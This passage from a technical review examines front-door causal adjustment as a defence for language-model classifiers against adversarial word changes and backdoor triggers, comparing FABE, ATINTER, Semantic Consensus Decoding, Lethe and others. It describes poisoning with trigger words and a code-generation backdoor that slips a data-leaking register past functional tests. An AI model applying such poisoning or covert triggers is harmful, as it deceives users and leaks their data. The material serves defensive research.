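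One way around this is to define Y as a human reader's judgement, which comes after the text and is already the standard for judging adversarial perturbations. The causal question is then how the text affects a reader, with the star rating as a proxy for the reader's judgement. This requires readers always to recognise the sentiment the writer intended, an assumption that Gui and Veitch make explicitly in their own setting and that fails when readers miss irony.

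Causal direction also affects what an attack changes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists adversarial examples among the topics for which causal direction matters. Jin and colleagues start from the principle that the process producing a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. In a causal task, someone who alters texts changes only the cause, and readers judge any given text as they did before, so a model that had learned how readers judge would still be right. In an anticausal task, the attacker interferes with the mechanism, which is how opinions become text. Jin and colleagues did not test attacks, but they reviewed over 30 published findings on adapting models to new sources of text. The results were consistent with their prediction that adaptation should be easier in causal tasks.

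### Whether a correct estimate is a robust one

Suppose that all the assumptions hold and the estimate is exact. An attacker may still be able to change the output. Write g(m) for the inner sum of the formula, Σₓ' P(y | m, x') P(x'). The text to be classified does not appear in g, only in P(m | x). For a clean text x and its altered version x̃,

P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x̃)) = Σₘ [P(m | x) − P(m | x̃)] g(m)

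Since g(m) is an average of probabilities, it lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is largest if g(m) is 1 for every m that is more likely under the clean text and 0 for every other m. It then equals the total probability that the attacker has moved from one set of mediator values to another. This quantity is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = ½ Σₘ |P(m | x) − P(m | x̃)|

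The same reasoning with x and x̃ exchanged covers a difference in the other direction, so

|P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(x̃))| ≤ TV

In the original worked example, g is 0.75 for a text that states a criticism and 0.25 for one that does not. Suppose a rewriter produces many paraphrases of a negative review, and 90% of them contain a criticism. The estimated probability of a negative label is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. An attacker rewords the review so that only 20% of the paraphrases contain the criticism, although a human reader would still notice it in the review. The distance is 0.7, the estimate falls to 0.35, and the label flips. If the rewording had lowered the share only to 80%, the distance would have been 0.1 and the estimate 0.65. No change with a distance below 0.20 could lower an estimate of 0.70 to 0.50.

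A fixed encoder gives each text a single value of M, so the distance is 0 if the attacker leaves the representation unchanged and 1 if it changes at all. When the distance is 1, the bound guarantees nothing. The classifier may still resist the attack, but only if g changes little between the two representations, and the causal argument does not imply that it will.

The proof of the bound uses none of Pearl's conditions, and the bound holds for any g between 0 and 1, including one learned from heavily confounded data. A mediator that ignored the text would make the classifier perfectly robust, but the classifier would then give every text the same label. The front-door design restricts the attacker, who can affect the output only by changing M. Protection against a test-time change therefore requires a mediator that the change cannot affect.

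If Y is a reader's judgement and readers would judge x and x̃ alike, the true P(y | do(x)) is the same for both, so an estimate that was correct for every text would be robust. But the data support the estimate only for texts like those in training. Statistical guarantees have a similar limit. *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding* (Vovk and Wang, 2026) extends a method with finite-sample guarantees to the front-door setting. The method outputs a set of labels that misses the true one with a probability of at most 1/α, or 5% for α = 20. The proof assumes that x is fixed before the data arrive, but an attacker chooses x̃ after seeing how the trained system behaves.

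The confounding is in the training data, where it links wording to labels. Once trained, a classifier computes its output from the text alone, apart from any randomness the program adds. The reviewer's severity can affect the output only through the text, so it makes no difference to the output whether a text was observed or set by intervention. The effect of replacing "found" with "discovered" can be measured by making the change and running the program. Causal adjustment can only change which function the classifier learns from the training data.

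A trigger attack adds confounding to the training data, where an adjustment can address it. A test-time attacker, however, creates no confounding and can exploit any weakness in the learned function, whether or not it comes from confounding.

### Weaker conditions and repairs

Several recent papers make the front-door criterion easier to satisfy. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder*, allow the mediator to share a cause W with the text and the label, provided that the data record it. Film genre is a possible example, since it may affect a reviewer's vocabulary, the faults that the reviewer mentions and the rating. The formula then works within each genre and averages over genres:

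P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w) Σₘ P(m | x, w) Σₓ' P(y | m, x', w) P(x' | w)

Xu and colleagues also treat the case where the mediator is unmeasured. They learn a representation of it from its observable effects, assuming at least three independent proxies with little noise. Three encoders that read the same text would hardly be independent.

Wu and Robeva keep the condition that no open back-door path runs from X to M, but replace the other two with a weaker condition that no open path starting with an arrow out of X reaches Y once M is fixed. This allows two mediators to share a hidden cause. For example, M could consist of a review's tone and criticisms, both influenced by the reviewer's mood. The new condition still rules out a hidden common cause of the mediator and the label, so it does not cover the example in which the estimate was 0.26.

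The formula also assumes that the label does not affect the mediator. Wu and Robeva show what happens otherwise with two independent coin tosses, X and Y, and a mediator M that is set with equal probability to 0, 1, X or Y. X has no effect on Y, so the correct probability is 1/2, but the formula gives 8/15. A summary written by someone who has already seen the star rating would be a mediator of this kind. Wu and Robeva assume that every combination of observed values has a positive probability, so their result does not apply to a fixed encoder.

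Another approach is to merge variables in the graph until the ordinary front-door criterion applies, for example by treating two causes as a single joint cause. *Front-Door Reducibility* (Mao and Little, 2025) proves that the front-door formula is valid for the merged variables exactly when such a grouping satisfies the criterion, and gives an algorithm that finds a grouping if one exists. This probably helps text classifiers little, since they usually treat the whole text as a single cause already.

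A hidden cause of the mediator needs a stronger remedy. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) shows that the effect is still identifiable if the data contain two suitable proxies for the hidden cause. If the hidden cause is a reviewer's severity, the proxies might be the reviewer's average rating of other films and the number of complaints they have sent to the site. Each proxy must be related to the other variables only in permitted ways, and together the proxies must vary enough with the hidden cause. No test on the data can confirm this second requirement, called completeness. An attacker could also open a new account, which has no history to use as a proxy.

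These results let someone estimate an effect from a wider range of training data, but they do not make the mediator harder for an attacker to change at test time.

### Few convincing applications

Critics have doubted from the start that the conditions are often met. The statisticians Cox and Wermuth, quoted by Vovk and Wang, commented on Pearl's 1995 paper that situations where one could confidently assume the conditions seem "likely to be exceptional". *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) reports that empirical researchers have rarely applied the criterion, and almost never in the social sciences. Bellemare and Bloem note that Pearl always uses the example of smoking, tar and lung cancer when he writes about it. Guo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to hidden confounding, which, where it is a concern, usually affects the mediator too.

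In a later version of *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2021) present what they call the first application to observational data in which the assumptions plausibly hold. They studied Uber and Lyft passengers who were offered the option of sharing a car with a stranger. Passengers who agreed tipped less, but they may have been less generous to begin with. Actual sharing can serve as the mediator because passengers who agree share only if the company's algorithm finds a match. The estimate suggested that most of the difference in tips came from differences between the passengers who agreed and those who didn't. Even in this favourable case, passengers who don't agree never share, so the data contain no evidence of how sharing would have affected their tips.

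A program that paraphrases text at random resembles the algorithm that matches passengers, because neither the writer nor the annotator controls what it does. But the annotators never read the paraphrase, whereas the passengers did sit next to the stranger. A designer could close this gap by having people label the paraphrases. The original wording and its author would then affect those labels only through the paraphrase, and an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled paraphrases would need no front-door adjustment.

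## Rewritten text as the mediator

FABE (Front-door Adjustment for Backdoor Elimination) paraphrases each incoming text and gives the classifier the paraphrase instead of the original. Liu, Xu and colleagues presented it in 2024 in *Causality Based Front-door Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Language Models*. It defends against trigger attacks rather than word changes at test time, and the paraphrasing is meant to remove the trigger.

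### The attacker as the confounder

A trigger attack fits the front-door graph better than most of the examples so far. The hidden common cause is the attacker's decision to poison a particular training text, as in the earlier graph for poisoned images. In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 reviews, half of them negative. The attacker picks 50 reviews at random, adds "cf" to each and labels them all positive.

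| Content | Contains "cf" | Reviews | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | 25 | 25 |
| Negative | No | 475 | 0 |
| Positive | Yes | 25 | 25 |
| Positive | No | 475 | 475 |

An ordinary classifier learns to call a negative review positive if it contains "cf", because all 25 such reviews have that label. Now apply the front-door formula, with the review's content as the mediator m and a predictor that takes from x' only whether the trigger is present. The trigger occurs in 5% of the reviews, so for negative content the inner sum is

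Σₓ' P(positive | negative content, x') P(x') = 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.05

The review stays negative with or without "cf". The attacker's influence is now limited to the share of the training data they poisoned, and they would have to poison more than half of it to flip the label.

This is what front-door adjustment could do against a trigger in ideal conditions. But the calculation needs the poisoned training data and a predictor with two separate inputs, and a defender who has downloaded a finished classifier has neither.

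### From the formula to a rewriter

FABE works around this by placing a second language model, the defence model, in front of the poisoned one. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes three modules. The first samples candidates for the mediator, which are texts with the same meaning as the input. The second estimates the true causal effect, and the third searches for the mediator to use. These modules seem to correspond to P(m | x), the inner sum and the outer sum of the formula, except that FABE searches instead of summing over every possible paraphrase.

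According to Hugging Face's model card, *Frontdoor-Adjustment-Backdoor-Elimination (FABE)*, the defence model is LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a chat model with seven billion parameters. FABE's developers fine-tuned it for 24 hours on eight graphics processors with Tuna, a method that teaches a model to favour the better-ranked of several answers. They then ran it inside OpenBackdoor, a toolkit for testing trigger attacks and defences. The diversity penalty setting controls how much the candidates differ.

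Pearl's first condition, full mediation, holds almost automatically for the classifier's output, because the output of a classifier that takes only the paraphrase as input cannot depend on anything in the original that the paraphrase omits.

The inner sum is the weak point. Write f(y | m) for the poisoned classifier's output on a paraphrase m, and w(m) for the weight that the defence gives to that paraphrase. The closest a defender can get to the front-door formula with a one-input classifier is

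P(y | do(x)) ≈ Σₘ w(m) f(y | m)

The right-hand side has no x'. In the example with "cf", the proper inner sum was 0.05 for negative content even if the trigger was still there. But f is the poisoned classifier itself, which gives about 0 for a negative paraphrase without "cf" and about 1 for one that still contains it. A rewriting defence therefore has to remove the trigger, which the full formula does not require.

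How the defence combines its candidate paraphrases matters a good deal. Suppose that the trigger survives in 30% of the paraphrases of a negative review, and that the classifier's probability for "positive" is 0.99 with the trigger and 0.05 without it. A single paraphrase picked at random lets the attack through 30% of the time. Averaging over many gives 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.33, so the label is correct every time. If the trigger survives in 60% of paraphrases, the average is 0.61 and the attack always succeeds, although a single random paraphrase would have stopped it 40% of the time. Averaging therefore helps when the rewriter usually removes the trigger and hurts when it usually leaves it in. A search can do better than either method if it can recognise a paraphrase without the trigger, but this is hard for a defender who does not know what the trigger is.

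### What the headline figure means

Liu and colleagues report that FABE reduced the attack success rate from 93.63% to 15.12%, compared with 66.61% for the best of the other defences they tried. They describe this as an improvement of 2.91 times, which is the ratio of FABE's reduction (78.51 percentage points) to the best baseline's (27.02). The attack success rate under the best baseline is about 4.4 times the rate under FABE.

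The attacks were BadNets, which inserts rare words; AddSent, which inserts a fixed sentence; and SynBkd, the syntax attack introduced earlier as HiddenKiller. The survey lists the defended models as BERT, T5 and LLaMA2, which differ greatly in size. Liu and colleagues name style as another possible trigger, but the tests behind the headline figure covered only words, sentences and syntax.

An average over such different attacks can hide large differences between their results. Many older defences look for words that make a text less fluent, which works for "cf" but not for a grammatical sentence or an unusual clause order. A filter that cut the rare-word attack to 10% and left the other two at 95% would average 66.7%, very near the best baseline's figure. The 15.12% average could likewise come from roughly 5% for two of the attacks and 35% for the third.

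Some of the remaining 15.12% may have nothing to do with the trigger. A classifier also calls some negative reviews positive by mistake, and the attack success rate counts these too. If it mislabels 8% of paraphrased negative reviews without a trigger and 94% of those with one, a success rate of 15.12% means that the trigger survived in only about 8% of the texts. A careless rewriter would add mistakes of its own, which is why any figure of this kind needs clean accuracy beside it. (A rewriter that turned every text into a complaint would bring the attack success rate to zero if "positive" were the target.)

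### Selecting the candidate with the largest effect

*Enhancing Front-door Defense with Causal Effect Maximization in Large Language Models* (2026), a successor to FABE, keeps the front-door idea but chooses among candidates by maximising individual treatment effects. It criticises existing causal defences for their heavy computation and poor choice of candidates.

An individual treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes to one particular case:

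ITE = Y(treated) − Y(untreated)

If the treatment is to replace the original text with a candidate paraphrase, one can run the classifier on both versions and measure the effect as the change in its output. In medicine, nobody can observe the equivalent effect for an individual patient, who either takes the drug or does not. Measuring the change in the classifier's output requires no access to the model's internals, which fits the paper's description of a defence for black-box models.

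The rule makes sense for a triggered text. Suppose a negative review contains the trigger "cf", and the poisoned classifier gives it a 0.99 probability of being positive. One paraphrase keeps the trigger and scores 0.98, and another drops it and scores 0.06. The second has a much larger effect, and it is the right one to use.

The same rule could cause errors on clean text. Suppose a positive review scores 0.97 and its three paraphrases score 0.96, 0.95 and 0.30, the last because it turned "not bad at all" into "bad". Choosing the largest effect would pick the paraphrase that got the meaning wrong. A defence of this kind needs to check that paraphrases preserve meaning, and its results depend on how good that check is. The paper reports clean accuracy comparable to that of earlier causal defences, so the problem seems to have been manageable on its test sets.

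The reported average reduction in attack success, again for trigger attacks, is 6.4% compared with those earlier defences. A rate of 15.12% would fall to 8.72% if that means percentage points, but only to about 14.2% if it is a relative reduction.

### Whether the formula or the rewriting does the work

Liu and colleagues removed parts of FABE in turn and concluded that complying with the front-door criterion and the adjustment formula is important. They also think this explains why earlier defences failed. But this kind of experiment can show only that a module helps, not why. A module that ranks paraphrases would lower the attack success rate if it happened to rank fluent text without strange strings higher, whether or not its scores estimated a causal effect. A more telling comparison would keep the rewriter and the number of candidates fixed and replace the causal weighting with a plain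 majority vote.

A stronger clue is in the model card on Hugging Face, which recommends a diversity penalty of 0.1 against BadNets and AddSent and 1.0 against SynBkd. The front-door formula doesn't explain this tenfold difference, which would make sense if the defence works mainly by rewriting the text. A paraphrase close to the original can drop a stray word, but it will usually keep the clause order, which is the trigger in SynBkd. More varied candidates are more likely to include one with a different structure. The recommendation also weakens FABE's stated advantage of needing no assumptions about the trigger's form, because a defender has to guess the attack to choose between 0.1 and 1.0. The rewriting is probably the most important part of the method, and the code's repository is named "Instruct-as-backdoor-cleaner", which fits that reading.

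It helps to look at a rewriter that makes no causal claims. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, built one called ATINTER against test-time perturbations. The idea is to undo the attacker's changes before the classifier sees the text. An attack usually proceeds in steps, each of which lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label:

x → x̂₁ → x̂₂ → … → x̂ₖ

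Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, on every text in the training set. They saved the intermediate and final versions and trained the language model T5 to turn each one back into the original text x. They also included unaltered texts, with the same text as the desired output, so that the rewriter would learn to leave normal input unchanged. They did not change the classifier, a BERT model.

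They then attacked the defended classifier in five ways, with no limit on queries. TextFooler, PWWS and BAE replace words, DeepWordBug alters characters, and TextBugger does both. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified texts for which each attack failed to change the classifier's prediction, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news items on four topics.

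| Test set and defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, none | 92.4% | 4.8% | 31.3% | 33.9% | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| SST-2, ATINTER | 92.0% | 24.0% | 40.5% | 34.2% | 22.9% | 25.3% |
| AG News, none | 94.9% | 18.2% | 47.7% | 84.8% | 43.2% | 38.9% |
| AG News, ATINTER | 94.7% | 73.0% | 63.9% | 87.3% | 63.9% | 49.7% |

Rewriting alone improves robustness and barely lowers clean accuracy. It even helps against misspellings, although the rewriter trained only on word replacements. Protection is weak on short texts, however. On SST-2, TextFooler still succeeds 76% of the time, and robust accuracy as defined earlier is only about 22% (0.92 × 24.0%). The rewriter made almost no difference on SST-2 against BAE, which uses a language model to pick more natural-looking replacements.

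Larger rewriters did much better. Averaged over the five attacks on SST-2, the surviving share was 20.4% with no defence, 21.9% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters, 29.4% with 220 million, 37.8% with 770 million and 45.9% with three billion. The training procedure was the same each time, so the gains came from a more capable language model. FABE's rewriter has more than twice as many parameters as the largest of these, so some of its lead over older defences may be due to size. ATINTER's results can't be used to estimate how much, because the attacks are too different.

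The rewriter also transferred to classifiers and topics it had not trained for. The one trained on SST-2 with BERT raised the surviving share under TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1% for RoBERTa, another language model, and from 18.2% to 30.8% for a classifier of news topics. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the share rose only from 1.1% to 2.8%. The pattern suggests that the rewriter learned what TextFooler's edits look like in general, more than anything about sentiment. No part of the system estimates P(y | do(x)).

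Comparing ATINTER's 76% with FABE's 15% would be unfair because the attackers are constrained differently. A trigger attacker fixes the trigger during training, so the defence succeeds if the rewriter removes it, whereas a test-time attacker can keep trying edits until one survives the rewriter and still fools the classifier.

ATINTER learned to copy normal-looking text, which protects clean accuracy. But a copied trigger still works, so ATINTER would probably do little against AddSent, whose trigger is an ordinary sentence. A paraphraser like FABE rewrites everything, so it might remove such triggers, but it is also more likely to lose the text's meaning.

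### Triggers that survive a faithful rewrite

A rewriter is supposed to preserve meaning, so it tends to drop a meaningless trigger such as "cf" but may keep one that means something. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, study this problem in code generation rather than classification, using language models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. One attack changes "provide Verilog module" to "provide security Verilog module". The poisoned model then adds a hidden register that copies the circuit's input and can leak it, and the design still passes its functional tests.

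A faithful paraphrase of that request would keep "security", since the user apparently asked for it. A looser one might drop the word, but it might also drop "8-bit" or "synchronous", and then the circuit would be wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore criticize paraphrasing for corrupting the requirements that determine what the hardware does.

Their own defence assumes that attackers put triggers in the parts of a request that do not affect function. A small language model extracts the functional part: "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" becomes "8-bit synchronous counter". If E is this extraction step and x ⊕ t is the request x with the trigger t inserted, the assumption is

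E(x ⊕ t) = E(x)

Under this condition, the mediator is the same with and without the trigger, so the total variation distance from the previous section is zero and the trigger cannot affect anything computed from the mediator alone. Yang and colleagues reached the condition by thinking about attackers' incentives, without using a causal graph.

They keep the rest of the request, because harmless descriptions often improve the code. As the model writes, it computes the probabilities of the next piece of code twice, once from the full request and once from the functional part. When the two differ sharply, the system gives more weight to the probabilities from the functional part. Over three attacks and three models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 89% to 2.16% on one benchmark and 1.39% on another. The rate was at least 10 percentage points higher with each of the other defences,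 which were paraphrasing, translating the request into another language and back, and filtering out odd words.

The assumption may not hold as well for text classifiers. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker who puts the trigger in a functional requirement risks failing the tests that engineers run on every circuit, but film reviews go through no such tests. An attacker could use an actor's name as the trigger, and any decent paraphrase would keep it. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues describe existing attacks on language models that similarly use a topic, such as Joe Biden, as the trigger. A rewriter can't remove such a trigger without changing what the text is about.

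A style trigger is easier to remove in principle. A rewriter that puts everything into plain modern English should remove a Biblical style without changing the correct label, as long as the label doesn't depend on the style. Attacks that need several triggers at once may be easier still. Chen and colleagues describe one that works only if every trigger word is present, so a rewriter has to remove just one of them. If each word survives a paraphrase 40% of the time, independently of the others, two words both survive 16% of the time and three all survive about 6% of the time.

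Nobody seems to have tested FABE on these harder cases. Chen and colleagues compare 17 defences, including their own, and enter question marks for FABE's overall score and for its performance against multi-trigger attacks, topic and style triggers, and triggers planted by editing a model's weights directly. The last should make little difference to a rewriter, which acts on the text regardless of how the trigger got into the model.

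### Repairing the poisoned model instead

A defender with access to the model's weights can try to remove the link between trigger and label, so that the trigger has no effect even if it reaches the classifier. None of the following three defences uses a causal formula.

*Lethe* is for a customer who paid another company to fine-tune a model and suspects that the company poisoned it. The customer trains a second copy on a small clean sample, less than 10% of the training data, and merges its weights with those of the suspect model to dilute whatever the attacker added. A program also picks out keywords in the input, looks up neutral explanations of them and attaches these to the text. For "I feel so relaxed and happy when I'm in the water frankly", it adds explanations of "relaxed" and "happy", which should draw the model's attention to the words that matter. Chen and colleagues tested the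 method on five language models against eight attacks, on tasks that included classification, and report that it reduced attack success by up to 98%.

Unlike FABE, this second step leaves the trigger in place and adds material that competes with it, so it cannot lose any of the original meaning.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the trigger. It uses a language model to propose possible triggers and rewards it according to how the poisoned model responds. The poisoned model is then trained to give correct labels even when the discovered triggers are present. Attack success fell by 76.2% on average, 13.7% better than the next-best defence. The reduction is close to FABE's 78.51 points, although the tests differed. FABE's much larger lead over its nearest rival may be due as much to weak rivals as to FABE's own strength.

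*Patcher* (2026) achieves the most complete removal, by repairing a poisoned language model after training. On SST-2 with the Falcon model, the success rate of BadNets fell from 94% to 1%, while accuracy on normal sentences fell from 95% to 92%. The success rates of three other attacks fell from 95–97% to 3% or less. Most of the ten other defences compared had almost no effect. Further fine-tuning, for example, left BadNets at 94%. Even an unpoisoned model had an "attack success rate" of 3% from ordinary mistakes, so little of the attacks' effect remained after the repair.

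| Defence | What it changes | Test | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABE | The input text | Word, sentence and syntax triggers | From 93.63% to 15.12% |
| Yang and colleagues | How the model generates its output | Verilog code generation, three attacks | From 89% to 2.16% and 1.39% |
| Chen and colleagues | The model's weights and the prompt | Classification and generation, eight attacks | Reduced by up to 98% |
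| Zhang and colleagues | The model, by training on discovered triggers | Average over their experiments | Reduced by 76.2% |
| *Patcher* | The model, after training | BadNets on SST-2 | From 94% to 1% |

The rows come from different models and tasks, and "up to 98%" is a best case while other figures are averages, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. But the results do make it hard to argue that defending against triggers requires causal adjustment.

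Rewriting remains attractive to someone who can use a classifier only by sending it text, for example through a company's online service, and so cannot retrain it or merge it with other models. The survey nevertheless lists FABE among defences that need full access to the model before deployment. Chen and colleagues class it as a defence at prediction time, which fits a system that edits inputs much better. Rewriting requires running an extra language model on every text. Gupta and colleagues measured 95 milliseconds per prediction with ATINTER, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier. FABE's rewriter has about thirty times as many parameters as ATINTER's standard one.

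## Internal representations and written reasoning as the mediator

FABE needs an extra language model to produce its mediator. Other methods look for a mediator in what a language model already produces, either its internal representation of a text or the reasoning it writes before answering. These methods are mainly meant to remove spurious correlations, not to stop attackers. None of the papers on them describes a trigger attack or an attacker who searches for word changes that fool the finished system.

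### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues, whose averaged patches came up earlier, use two copies of BERT: the original, and one that they fine-tuned on labelled reviews. They make four assumptions:

- *Decomposition.* Each text X consists of a causal part C and a spurious part S, and only C affects the label Y.
- *Paired representations.* The original BERT gives the text a representation R₀, and the fine-tuned copy gives it a representation R₁. Both contain the same C, but S differs between them.
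- *Local features.* The fine-tuned copy also provides features Φ of short stretches of the text. These depend on the text only through R₁, and they help to predict the label.
- *Sufficient mediator.* Φ affects Y only through C. Once C is set, setting Φ as well changes nothing: P(y | do(φ), do(c)) = P(y | do(c)).

The second assumption does most of the work. If only C stays the same between the two representations, a program can find C by looking for what they share. Yu and colleagues train a function f to do this by minimising

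L = E‖f(r₀) − f(r₁)‖² − H(f(r₀)) − H(f(r₁))

The first term is the average squared distance between the two outputs, which is small when f keeps only what R₀ and R₁ have in common. The distance would also be zero if f gave the same output for every text, which would be useless. Subtracting the entropy H, which measures how much the outputs vary from text to text, penalises constant outputs. An existing theorem guarantees that this procedure finds C, provided that S varies between the two representations.

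The local features come from the ten patches. A small neural network processes the averaged word representations, and during training the program shuffles the results so that each text's c is paired with the local features of another text. To classify a text, the program again combines its c with the local features of other texts and averages the outputs:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | φ′, c) P(φ′ | x′) P(x′)

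The sum runs over φ′ and x′. In the published algorithm, the other texts come from the batch being classified, not from the training data. A review's label can therefore depend on which other reviews are in its batch, and someone who submits many texts at once could influence the average.

### How much of the spurious feature remains

Yu and colleagues added a spurious feature to positive and negative reviews from Yelp and Amazon by attaching a meaningless suffix to the words "the" and "and", producing strings like "thexxxxx". In training, 90% of negative reviews had one suffix and 90% of positive reviews had another. They lowered this share in steps across the test sets to 10%, where the suffix usually indicates the wrong label. A third data set mixed reviews from the two sites and used strings such as "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy". Each training set had 5,000 texts per label.

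The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. F1 combines precision (the share of texts given a label for which that label is correct) and recall (the share of texts that should get a label that do get it). When labels are equally common, as they are here, F1 is usually close to accuracy.

| Method | Yelp, 90% | Yelp, 10% | Amazon, 90% | Amazon, 10% | Mixed, 90% | Mixed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
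| Simple classifier on the original BERT | 86.4 | 26.9 | 87.9 | 17.8 | 87.8 | 15.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.9 | 49.2 | 92.4 | 49.3 | 91.4 | 37.8 |
| c alone | 93.0 | 57.8 | 92.2 | 53.4 | 91.1 | 42.3 |
| c with the text's own local features | 92.4 | 51.1 | 91.8 | 48.0 | 90.0 | 15.1 |
| Full method | 93.0 | 58.4 | 92.4 | 56.4 | 90.6 | 49.2 |

On Yelp, ordinary fine-tuning fell 44 points, from 93 to 49, while the full method fell 35 points, to 58. That is a real improvement, but random guessing would score about 50. In theory, a classifier based on P(y | do(x)) should ignore the suffix and so do equally well on every test set. Across the three data sets, the full method prevented between a sixth and a quarter of the loss seen with ordinary fine-tuning.

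The first row of the table suggests why so much of the problem remained. The original BERT had not been trained on these labels, yet a simple classifier on top of its representation fell to 26.9 on Yelp, so R₀ clearly contains the suffix. The fine-tuned copy receives the same text, so R₀ and R₁ can share the suffix, and the training loss keeps what they share. The theorem requires the spurious part to differ between the two representations, but comparing two models on one unchanged text does not ensure this.

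The front-door averaging itself contributed less than the headline comparison suggests. On the hardest test sets, it added 0.7 points on Yelp, 3.0 on Amazon and 7.0 on the mixed data, compared with using c alone. A baseline with no causal component, which averages the model's weights from several moments in training, scored 47.4 on the hardest mixed test, within two points of the full method. With around 7,000 training texts per label, the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and the full method became insignificant.

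Yu and colleagues mention adversarial examples as one kind of shift that their theory covers, but they ran no attack. They assigned the suffixes at random, at fixed rates. Their results do allow an estimate for one very simple attack, in which the attacker always attaches the suffix that goes with the wrong label. Let a be the accuracy on reviews with the usual suffix and b the accuracy on reviews with the misleading one. If a share p of the test reviews have the usual suffix, the overall accuracy is

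pa + (1 − p)b

If we treat F1 as accuracy, the Yelp scores at 90% and 10% give b ≈ 44% for ordinary fine-tuning and b ≈ 54% for the full method. The same values of a and b predict both scores at p = 50% to within 0.2 points, so the estimate seems sound. An attacker who could only switch a suffix would therefore cause errors on nearly half of all reviews, even with the causal method. An attacker who could also change words would have many more options.

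Yu and colleagues remark in their conclusion that pre-trained language models are already highly resilient to input changes, because planting a spurious feature took considerable effort. That is hard to accept given TextFooler's success against an undefended BERT, described in the previous section. A model can resist a suffix chosen in advance and still be easy to fool with words an attacker finds by trial and error.

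### Written reasoning as the mediator

Large language models can classify texts without further training. The user describes the task in a prompt, adds a few solved examples, called demonstrations, and asks for a label. Models often do better if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Self-consistency, a common refinement, samples many chains for the same text and takes a majority vote on their answers.

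*Causal Prompting* uses the chain of thought as the mediator between the prompt and the answer. The hidden confounder is the bias that the model absorbed from its pre-training data. The method works entirely through prompts, so it can also run on commercial models whose weights and probabilities are secret. It has four steps:

1. The model writes 40 chains for the same text, at a setting that makes its output vary.
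2. An encoder turns each chain into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the chains into eight groups. The chain closest to the centre of each group represents it.
3. For each of these eight chains, a program searches the training data for examples on which the model made a similar mistake. It puts them into a new prompt, each with the wrong reasoning and a corrected version, and adds the original text. The model then improves its chain and answers, ten times over.
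4. The 80 answers go into a vote, in which each group has a weight equal to its share of the original 40 chains.

In symbols, with C_k for the k-th group,

P(a | do(x)) ≈ Σₖ (|C_k| / 40) × (share of the ten answers for group k that equal a)

In an invented example with two groups, suppose that 24 chains focus on a film's wonderful acting and end in "positive", while 16 focus on the reviewer walking out and end in "negative". A majority vote gives "positive". After the model is given corrected examples, five of ten answers from the first group and nine of ten from the second are negative. Weighting each group by its share of the chains gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 for "negative", so the label changes.

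The encoder needs its own training because BERT may encode chains very differently even when the language model treats them as equivalent. The developers prompt the language model to paraphrase each chain, then train the encoder to place the chain close to its paraphrase and far from unrelated chains.

### Where the prompts depart from the formula

The group sizes are a reasonable estimate of P(m | x). The problem is the inner sum, Σₓ' P(y | m, x') P(x'), which should average over other prompts, weighted by how common they are. The whole training set does not fit in a prompt, so for classification tasks the method uses only the two or three most similar examples. More importantly, the prompt still contains the text to be classified. The model's answer is therefore conditioned on x where the formula requires x', and as shown earlier, using x in both places gives the ordinary prediction P(y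 | x).

Choosing the examples at random would be closer to the front-door adjustment formula, since a random sample represents P(x'). But in an experiment in *Causal Prompting* with the language model LLaMA3, random examples lowered accuracy from 87.95% to 86.13% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.76% to 52.99% on harder algebra problems. The method seems to benefit from showing the model corrections of mistakes like its own, which is not part of front-door adjustment.

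The developers also replaced the weighted vote with a plain majority vote over the same 80 answers, a comparison that would have been useful for FABE. Accuracy fell to 81.35% on GSM8K and 45.07% on the algebra problems. The weights clearly matter, but any method that summarised 40 chains by eight representatives would need them, whether or not it estimated a causal effect, because a group of 20 chains should count for more than a group of one.

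### Results on altered texts

The developers ran three classification tasks on original and altered texts. The sentiment task is to identify the opinion about one named feature of a laptop, such as its battery. The inference task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The fact-checking task is to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. All demonstrations came from unaltered texts. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

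| Model and method | Sentiment, original | Sentiment, altered | Inference, original | Inference, altered | Fact-checking, original | Fact-checking, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, self-consistency | 75.2 | 42.6 | 36.9 | 30.0 | 77.8 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA2, Causal Prompting | 73.0 | 64.7 | 55.1 | 46.3 | 89.0 | 77.1 |
| LLaMA3, self-consistency | 80.6 | 73.5 | 76.2 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 79.1 |
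| LLaMA3, Causal Prompting | 79.8 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 58.6 | 95.4 | 82.3 |
| GPT-3.5, self-consistency | 79.9 | 71.8 | 76.9 | 56.1 | 91.0 | 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5, Causal Prompting | 82.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 62.5 | 94.6 | 82.5 |

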